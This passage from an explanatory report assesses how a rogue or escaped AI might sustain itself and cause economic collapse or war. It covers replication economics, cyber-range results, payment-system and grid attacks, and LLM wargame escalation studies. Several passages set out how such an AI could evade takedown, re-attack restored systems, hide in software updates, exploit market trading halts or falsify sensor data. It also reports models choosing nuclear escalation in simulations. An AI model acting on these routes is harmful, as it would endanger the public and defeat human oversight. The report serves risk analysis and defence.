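In this example, each copy earns $3 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, and a new copy costs $100 to set up. The running cost is the top of the Palisade range for a small model, and the other numbers are invented. Each copy's surplus of $1 an hour pays for one new copy every 100 hours, so without takedowns the population grows by 1 per cent an hour. The table starts with 100 copies and varies only the takedown rate.

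| Copies shut down each hour | Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unlimited | About 134,000 |
| 0.4% | About 10 days | About 7,500 |
| 1% | About 4 days | 100 |
| 1.5% | Just under 3 days | About 3 |
| 2% | About 2 days | None |

The population shrinks once the average copy lasts less than about four days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If defenders took that long in this example, the population would keep growing, although a cloud company might notice a suspicious customer sooner.

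Earnings matter as much as takedowns. If each copy earned $2 an hour instead of $3, it would only cover its running costs, and the population could not grow even if nobody shut any copies down. Rapid growth would also tend to reduce earnings, because thousands of copies selling the same service would push its price down. Fraud or theft might pay better, but would give banks and police a reason to look for the copies. The formula's figure of 134,000 therefore applies only if nothing limits growth, and a real population would run short of customers or computers.

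An AI running on stolen computers needs no income because the owners pay the bills. The number of copies grows if the average copy installs more than one working copy before someone shuts it down. In the Palisade tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, but the targets had been set up in advance. At the 6 per cent success rate recorded at the third machine, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce another, and each failure could alert a defender.

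### Breaking into other systems

AI models have become better at breaking into computer networks very quickly. AISI tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to take over fully, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

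In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But the range had no active defenders, and the models started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but that its performance against well-defended ones was unknown.

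AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with three separate network domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started without any login details and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

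On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run on its hardened cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

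The range took five months to design, build and secure. RFJ's French-language report *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that it had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but that the models solved it on its first use. AISI considers the results a lower bound, because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner could improve them.

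In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not operate for as long as a loss of control would require, because they reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. A model that works towards one goal for more than 40 hours, as in the runs above, has largely overcome that weakness, at least in this kind of task.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real target in some ways. It had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and an error in the range's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably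 break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

The lack of a security team in cyber ranges matters especially when assessing a rogue AI. A spy can steal a file and leave, but an AI that needs the network to run on must stay there while people look for it. Cyber ranges measure whether a model can get in, but give little indication of how long it could stay.

### A reach into the physical world

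An AI can cause physical damage without robots by taking control of the networked software that already runs power stations, water treatment works and factories. AISI's range "Cooling Tower" tests this with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed the test in April, getting stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in May. As with "The Last Ones", nobody was defending the system. A real plant may also have manual controls and mechanical safety devices that software cannot override.

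Sometimes the AI's operators would already have given it access, so it would not have to break in. Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI's "affordances", the ways it can act on the world, from its "permissions", what it is allowed to do with them. An AI at a waterworks might be connected to the pumps, which is an affordance, but need an engineer's approval to change their speed. If the company drops the approval step to save time, the AI gains a new permission without becoming more capable.

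Stix and colleagues expect competition to push organisations towards broader access of this kind. They argue that unless governments and companies manage that pressure, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems would have, or could get, enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as a malfunction or an unintended aim triggered it. They also warn that advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access.

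Early evidence suggests that AI agents are gaining broader access to financial tools. AISI studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect agents to these tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, newly published interfaces increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions as well as read data. The study covered only public listings and did not check whether the tools worked as advertised.

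People could also do physical work for an AI. A contractor needs only instructions and payment to replace a part or move a server, and may never learn that the customer is an AI. This could postpone the AI's need for robots, but only while it has money and nobody asks questions.

### The main obstacles, and what a state could remove

An AI without human backing faces three obstacles. Suitable chips are scarce outside professionally run data centres, and the owners of most of these centres monitor how customers use them. The machines also need people to replace failed parts and keep the cooling working. If the AI runs on rented or stolen computers, the data centre's staff do this work without the AI having to hire anyone, but only until they realise what they are maintaining.

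The third obstacle is that the hosting company might detect the AI. A replicating AI transfers very large files (the largest Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes) and uses GPUs heavily. But ordinary AI businesses do the same, and Air and colleagues found that their agents varied how they transferred and set up copies, so a company looking for one fixed pattern could miss them.

A rogue AI would also face companies and governments with far more computing power. They can run the same models, or better ones, in greater numbers to find and repair weaknesses. This makes it hard for a small number of stolen copies to outcompete the defenders, unless the defenders respond slowly or the AI is much more capable than anything they have.

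An adversary state could remove most of these obstacles. It could run the AI in its own data centres, with its own electricity and technicians, and no hosting company would check the customer's identity or close the account. It might not need to steal a model, because if it waited a few months it could download much of the ability it wanted. AISI found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading private models released four to seven months earlier.

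In the growth example, a subsidy of s dollars an hour for each copy changes the condition to r + s > c + d × k. A subsidy of $3 an hour would replace all of the copies' earnings, so they could spend all their time attacking. The takedown rate in the state's own data centres would be close to zero unless another country attacked the centres.

State backing helps less inside the target country. Copies of the AI there would still need suitable machines, and defenders could still shut them down. The state could avoid this by keeping the model at home and attacking over the network, but the target might be able to cut the connections the attack depends on. Even with state backing, the AI or the state's own spies would still have to gain access to a well-defended power grid or bank.

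If the state lost control of the AI, the state could cut the power to its own data centres. Any copies elsewhere would then have to find their own computers and income, just as copies of an AI that had escaped from a company would. But the state's protection might have given the AI months to place copies abroad and collect stolen passwords. An AI that escaped from a company's test would have to do this while its developer was already looking for it.

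## How a rogue AI could cause economic collapse

A rogue AI could crash financial markets, disable or falsify the records that banks use to make payments, or knock out a service that most others depend on, such as electricity. All three kinds of failure have happened on a smaller scale, through accidents or ordinary attacks, and people fixed them within hours, days or weeks. An economic collapse lasts for months, so a rogue AI would also have to prevent recovery.

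### How long a disruption would have to last

If a disruption halts a fraction f of economic activity for t days, the share of annual output lost is roughly:

loss = f × t / 365

The United States produces about $30 trillion a year. If an attack halted 30 per cent of that activity for 10 days, the loss would be 0.3 × 10 / 365, or about 0.8 per cent of a year's output ($250 billion). If the halt lasted 180 days, the loss would be about 15 per cent ($4.4 trillion). For comparison, American output fell by about 4 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and British output fell by about 10 per cent in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

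The formula counts every lost day equally, so it probably understates the difference between the two cases. After a short halt, people make up much of the loss, because a family that cannot buy a washing machine on Monday can buy one the next week. After a long halt, companies that have had no income for months go bankrupt, and their output does not return when the power comes back.

Past failures of markets and computer networks ended far sooner than 180 days.

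| Event | Loss | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flash crash**, 6 May 2010 | Almost $1 trillion of share value, most of it only briefly | About half an hour | Buyers returned after a five-second pause, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. |
| **Knight Capital**, 1 August 2012 | About $460 million | 45 minutes | Staff stopped the faulty software, and investors rescued the company within a week. |
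| **NotPetya**, June 2017 | About $10 billion | Days to weeks | Companies rebuilt their computer networks. The shipping company Maersk took ten days. |
| **CrowdStrike outage**, 19 July 2024 | About $5.4 billion for the largest American companies | Up to about ten days for nearly all computers | Technicians repaired many of the 8.5 million affected computers by hand. |

The figure for NotPetya, a destructive computer program, is a White House estimate. The CrowdStrike figure comes from the insurer Parametrix and leaves out Microsoft and all smaller companies. Both events cost more than the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use to separate a Deviation from a more serious loss of control, but a loss of $4.4 trillion would be about 440 times the loss from NotPetya.

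In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) similarly considers plausible AI accidents and cases of misuse that cost billions of dollars, and places all of them well below a national catastrophe. He adds that if such incidents happened often enough, their total cost could cancel out the economic benefits of AI.

### A market without buyers

On an ordinary day, people who sell shares often sell them to a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and earns the small difference between its two prices. Market makers try not to hold many shares for long, and they may stop buying when prices fall quickly for no clear reason.

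On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company began selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose price follows an index of large American companies. Its software aimed to sell at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. According to the US market regulators' joint investigation, high-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and then sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the software sold faster. Most other buyers had withdrawn, and in one 14-second period the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

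The futures exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to recover, although some shares briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from normal. US authorities eventually blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London and had placed very large orders that he meant to cancel. So an attacker may not need much money to add to a crash if the market is already under strain.

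A rogue AI could start a sell-off through stolen accounts or false news, and companies' own trading software could make it worse. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, examined what might happen if AI agents at many institutions reacted to the same information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one did what its owner intended. Committee member Jonathan Hall has warned that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

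Few British firms yet let agents act freely. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80 per cent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Only 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that only 105 firms gave full answers and that the results do not describe the whole sector. The committee considers that agents so far have limited use in the most important financial functions.

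Experiments from 2025 provide mixed evidence on whether AI traders would behave like a herd. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that learning algorithms in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. Alejandro Lopez-Lira simulated a market in which language models traded, and it produced realistic prices but also bubbles. He warned that models that respond similarly to the same prompt could move a market together.

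But two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, found less herding when they repeated a classic experiment with language models in place of people. The models relied more on private information than on other traders' behaviour, though they did herd when the instructions steered them towards the greatest profit. All three studies used artificial settings, as does Project Logos, in which the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

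The main defence against a crash is the circuit breaker, a trading halt that gives people time to find out what is happening. In the United States, before 3.25 p.m., all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and stops again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A 20 per cent fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. There are also five-minute pauses for individual shares. Regulators introduced the present thresholds after the flash crash, which had not triggered the older market-wide halts.

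The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and trading resumed each time. But halts can backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Traders rushed to sell before prices reached the limit, the markets closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule.

A trading halt helps most when the selling is caused by a mistake or rumour that people can correct in a few minutes. A rogue AI could start selling again after each halt, from different accounts and in different shares. It could also learn the thresholds for a halt and sell just before the market reached them, to encourage the kind of rush that happened in China.

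Such attacks are expensive, however. Knight Capital, an American broker, failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, and old code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders, costing the company more than $10 million a minute. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six of about 150 stocks, so Knight bore almost all of the loss. Share prices in general hardly moved. The owner's losses would not deter an AI that traded with a stolen account, but the broker could close the account, and an exchange could disconnect the broker.

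Authorities can also close the market for longer. American stock markets stayed shut for almost a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A crash does not always damage the wider economy. In October 1987, the main American stock index lost more than a fifth of its value in one day, and no recession followed.

A crash is more dangerous when it spreads to banks. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further (a fire sale). If they still cannot repay, the banks that lent to them lose money and may lend less to ordinary businesses. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England says hedge fund borrowing is high by historical standards and warns that forced sales could spread stress to banks. It also reports that recent falls in one market have had limited effects on others.

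### Payments and bank records

Most money exists only as entries in banks' computers. When a customer pays a bill, the customer's bank reduces one balance, the recipient's bank increases another, and the two banks settle the payment through their accounts at the central bank. An attacker could stop this process by disabling the computers or make it unreliable by changing the entries.

Technical faults have already interrupted payments between banks. One affected CHAPS, the British system for large payments, in August 2023, and another affected TARGET, the eurozone's system, in February 2025. Engineers restored both within a day. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites these outages as evidence that an operational fault can spill over into core financial markets.

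The disruption can spread because banks use the money they receive to make their own payments. A bank that is still working may run short of cash or hold on to what it has in case others fail to pay. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2020 that if one of the five most active American banks could not send payments, the effects would reach 38 per cent of the banking network on average.

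Customers can make the shortage worse by withdrawing their deposits. In March 2023, without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has warned that agents acting for ordinary customers could make bank runs faster still. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he also fears that banks may be unable to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent to use an account.

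Central banks normally stop this kind of panic by lending, since they can create as much of their own currency as banks need. Deposit insurance also gives most customers less reason to withdraw money. These measures work well when a sound bank is short of cash, but they do much less for a bank that no longer knows how much each customer owns.

Falsified records could be harder to deal with than disabled computers. If nobody at a bank notices the changes for several weeks, the bank will copy them into its backups. It may then have to choose between reopening with balances it does not trust and staying closed while staff check them. A rogue AI that still had access could change more entries after each correction, so the bank could never be sure it had finished.

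But falsifying a bank's records without anyone noticing would be difficult. A payment between banks normally leaves a record at both of them and in the system that connects them, and staff routinely compare these records. The AI would have to alter all the copies consistently, or create so many mismatches that people could not resolve them. No attacker is publicly known to have done this to a major bank. In the October 2026 attacks on Latin American financial organisations, the attackers stole data and gained access to accounts, but did not cause a payment system to fail.

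In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payment system. Their central estimate was that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, with a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on the attack's severity. The central estimate is less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in five years, and the highest is about 3 per cent. Losses of that size would be a very severe shock, but if spread evenly over the five years, they would fall well short of the 15 per cent in the 180-day example.

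### Failures in shared services

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Trains stopped, mobile networks failed as their batteries ran out, and many shops could accept only cash. Grid operators restored power by the next morning. Investigators found a problem with voltage control, not a cyberattack, but the blackout showed how many other services depend on electricity.

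Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and software from a provider, creates a similar dependence. Adrian and colleagues warn that a failure at one large provider could affect many financial institutions at once, and that companies and regulators often do not know where the most important dependencies are. After outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services in 2026, the Bank of England urged financial institutions not to rely on a single provider of critical software, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

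The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems that are tightly coupled, meaning one part affects the next before anyone can step in. Jackson applies this idea to AI agents. They act quickly and unpredictably, and companies are adding them to systems that Perrow already expected to fail from time to time.

The CrowdStrike outage began with one mistake in a tightly coupled system. CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers from attack, so banks, airlines and hospitals had given it deep access to their machines. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, millions of computers could not start properly, and many could not receive the correction over the internet, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

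NotPetya's makers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, used the same route on purpose. They hid the malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. Maersk, which then carried almost a fifth of the world's container cargo, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers over ten days. It still handled roughly 80 per cent of its normal volume in that time, because staff took bookings and tracked containers by hand.

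Manual work has also limited the damage from attacks on power grids. In December 2015, hackers whom American and Ukrainian officials linked to Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours.

NotPetya could not change its methods after its release. A rogue AI could watch which systems engineers restored first and attack those again. It could also exploit the repair work by hiding in a software update. Companies would then have to choose between installing updates that might carry the AI and leaving known weaknesses open. More capable defenders would not entirely remove this problem. The Bank of England expects AI to force financial companies to update their software more often, and it has warned that these updates could themselves cause disruption (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of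 financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026).

Defenders would also have little time to separate infected networks from healthy ones. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that in 2025 attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network, 65 per cent less than the year before.

An AI might also cause damage by attacking many weak targets. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, people remove the safeguards from a published model and use it to automate hacking. The attacks are not very sophisticated, but there are too many for retailers, logistics companies and local governments to cope with. Protecting a few critical institutions would do less to stop such attacks, although small companies tend to be easier to replace.

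Physical damage would be the most direct way to make an outage last. Engineers can reinstall software in days, but a large electrical transformer often takes more than a year to replace. If an attack destroyed many transformers, some regions might have to ration electricity for months, even after defenders had removed the AI. But mechanical safety devices might prevent such damage.

### What financial authorities expect

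In 2026 financial authorities began to treat advanced AI as a threat to the whole financial system, mainly because of Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had taken over a simulated company network. In April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Computer Weekly. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, said the international monetary system could not be protected against massive cyber risks, according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats*.

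In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026), the IMF warned that an AI that found one software weakness could use it against many banks at once, because they share so much software. Payments would fail, banks would run short of cash, and fire sales could follow. The IMF said the danger was still limited because few people had access to the most capable models, and because attackers found the specialised private software that banks use harder to break than public code.

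The first reason has since weakened, because models that anyone can download are now only months behind the leading private ones on general cyber tests. The second may still hold, because those tests did not use banks' own software.

On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions, called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" about the most capable AI (*FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026). Its chair, Andrew Bailey, told financial institutions to prepare for disruption at several companies at once (The Record, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also wanted them to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", or machines with nothing installed on them (PYMNTS, *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial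 Stability*). Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so the Board's warning and the Bank's are not independent opinions.

Surveys suggest that many people in finance share the concern. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of British financial firms that responded to a survey expected the cyber abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. In the Federal Reserve's survey for its November report, 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a significant risk to the financial system. The Federal Reserve figure is weaker evidence of concern about attacks, because it also includes people worried about AI companies' debts or a fall in their share prices.

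Most of these warnings are about criminals or states that use AI, but Barr also included rogue agents among the possible attackers. The Bank of England mentioned recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control agents, and it plans to include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial institutions would cope with disruption. None of these authorities has predicted an economic collapse, and the Bank of England still described the British financial system as resilient in November 2026.

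### Whether a shock could become a collapse

An economy may well recover before a shock becomes a collapse, because central banks can lend to banks that run short of cash, exchanges can close or cancel some trades, and companies can do a surprising amount of work by hand.

A bank strike in Ireland shows how well people can adapt. The country's main banks closed from May to November 1970, about as long as the 180-day halt in the example, but the economy did not collapse. People kept paying one another with cheques that nobody could clear until the banks reopened. The economist Antoin Murphy found that shopkeepers and pub owners helped this work because they knew their customers and could judge whose cheques to accept.

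Ireland had some advantages that the victims of a rogue AI might lack. The banks' records were safe, people expected the banks to reopen, and the electricity and telephones still worked. Many people today also carry little cash and buy from companies that do not know them personally.

Simultaneous attacks would be worse than the same attacks one at a time, because each emergency measure depends on other services. A central bank needs a working network to send its loans. Hospitals can run on generators, but someone has to order, pay for and deliver the fuel. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments prevented many bankruptcies by sending money to workers and companies through banks that were operating normally. If payments failed too, such support would be slow and hard to deliver.

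Losses from repeated attacks could also add up. If an attack halted 30 per cent of activity for 10 days and activity then recovered steadily over the next 30 days, the average daily loss during the recovery would be half that during the halt. The total loss would equal that of a 30 per cent halt lasting 25 days, or about 2 per cent of annual output. Six such attacks in a row would take 240 days and reduce annual output by about 12 per cent.

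This calculation assumes that the sixth attack is as effective as the first. Defenders would probably repair the weaknesses they found and disconnect vulnerable systems. If each attack halted half as much activity as the one before, the total loss from all six would be only about 4 per cent. The figures are invented and leave out bankruptcies and physical damage, but they show that the loss depends heavily on whether the AI can find new weaknesses faster than people can fix the old ones.

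Experts disagree about whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more. The IMF thinks attackers have the advantage because they can find and use a weakness faster than defenders can repair it. The Bank of England considered the question unresolved in July 2026, and Spain's central bank (Banco de España, 2026) also calls the balance uncertain. Banks can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before an attacker does, and Anthropic gave British banks access to Mythos to do this in April. Smaller companies and poorer countries may have to wait longer for the best defensive tools, even though they use much of the same software.

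## How a rogue AI could cause a catastrophic war

If a rogue AI disabled a country's banks or power stations, the government might blame another state and retaliate, which could start a war. An AI could also cause a war between major powers by giving leaders false data or bad advice that pushes them to escalate a crisis, or by taking over weapons and firing them. War could also break out if a state attacked a rival's AI project because it feared that the rival would lose control of its AI or use it to gain a decisive advantage.

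An AI would start the fighting itself only if it took over weapons. In the other three cases, people decide to use force because an AI has misled them or because they are afraid of one. Codes, locks and isolated networks can stop a machine from launching a missile, but they would not stop a president who has the right codes and believes a false warning.

The political scientist Karl Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that to cause a war, AI would have to give leaders a new motive to fight, and deterrence would also have to fail, meaning the leaders decided force was worth the risk. He thinks an AI is unlikely, at least in the near term, to gain control of military forces on a large scale and start wars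 by itself.

### Retaliation against the wrong country

Suppose two nuclear powers are disputing an island when an escaped AI shuts down one country's power grid. The attack came from computers in the other country, so the victim concludes its rival is preparing to invade and bombs the rival's naval bases. The rival knows it did not attack the grid, so it sees the bombing as unprovoked and fires back.

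The AI need not have intended any of this. It may have used computers in the rival country because they were cheap or poorly protected. An adversary could also build an AI to leave false evidence, as human hackers already do. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that imitated the work of North Korean hackers. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

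A country can also be the source of an attack without knowing it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents about a week after the break-in ended. A government in that position would deny the attack in good faith, and its denial would look like a lie when the truth came out.

So far, governments have responded slowly to cyberattacks. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after it spread, and the United States imposed sanctions in response. No cyberattack has started a war between major powers. A government that has lost its power grid still has its army and its nuclear weapons, so it can usually wait for better evidence.

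Waiting would be harder if the attack also affected the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that military AI systems depend on electricity, communications and commercial computing, so an attack on the power grid could also degrade a country's surveillance of its enemies. A government that suddenly cannot see what its rival is doing might assume that the rival intended this.

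### Nuclear warnings and the time to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. Staff have to detect the launch, check that it is real and reach the president, who might then have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back before the missiles land.

A rogue AI with access to missile warning computers could deliberately cause a false alarm like the one on 9 November 1979. That day, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

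The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and partly because ground radars detected no missiles. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

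Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and Soviet leaders might have waited even if he had reported an attack, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But tension was high, because less than four weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

Tension matters because the same alarm is more believable when people already expect an attack. Suppose that officers put the chance of an attack on a given day at a. The warning system never misses a real attack, but gives a false alarm on a fraction f of days without one. Then:

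chance that an alarm is real = a / (a + (1 − a) × f)

In an invented example, a nuclear warning system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and the chance of an attack on a calm day is 1 in 100,000. An alarm on a calm day then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If officers in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, then by their estimate the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. A rogue AI could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous without tampering with the warning system, by causing a crisis and waiting for an ordinary fault.

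The main safeguard against a false alarm is a second sensor of a different kind. If a satellite signals an attack but ground radars that should have detected it show nothing, officers can dismiss the alarm, as Petrov did. An AI would therefore have to falsify both sets of data consistently. If it succeeded, officers would trust the false alarm more than one from a single sensor. No AI is publicly known to have got into a nuclear warning system.

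Leaders can also risk doubting a warning if they know they could still retaliate after an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would be unlikely to give a state high confidence that it could destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once. The rival can hide submarines, move launchers at random and use decoys, and the attacker cannot test the whole plan beforehand. Fearon is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first, and he accepts that AI could make this fear worse.

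### AI advice in a crisis

Armed forces are starting to use AI to analyse intelligence, suggest targets and plan operations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people may accept an answer because it came from a machine (automation bias), especially when they are short of time or overloaded with information, or they may ignore a good system because it has been wrong before. People who rely on AI for years can also lose the skills they need to notice its errors.

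Automation bias has already killed people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado returning to base as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew trusted the system and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

An escaped AI, or one built by an adversary, could tamper with an AI adviser that officers trust, or feed it false data. The adviser could also go rogue itself, misleading officers in pursuit of an aim its developers never intended. Bad advice alone does not make an AI rogue if officers can switch it off. The Federation says a capable AI with broad access is like an insider threat, meaning a spy or disloyal employee who already has the organisation's passwords.

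Researchers have studied how language models behave in a crisis by having them play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in simulations with several fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

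The largest recent study of this kind is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

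In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided. If a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would replace it with a more extreme one, and only the model that had the accident knew it was unintended.

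The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic weapons for targets such as the enemy's cities and missile bases.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Threat of strategic strikes or above | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
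| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This figure counts any action above the threshold, including threats to launch strategic weapons, so actual use may have been less common. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice.

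No model chose a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks also did little to restrain the other side. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that the opponent had a chance to answer, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. Payne suggests that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. But the deadline games also had different storylines, so he cannot be sure the deadline caused the change.

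If time pressure makes models less cautious, a safety test without it could make a model look more cautious than it would be in a real crisis. Someone who could secretly edit a military model's instructions might also be able to change its advice by inventing a deadline.

Several features of these games limit their value as a forecast. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, whereas a real leader who launched first would expect the enemy to fire back. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. The sample was also small, at 21 games.

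The games also had no human players. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

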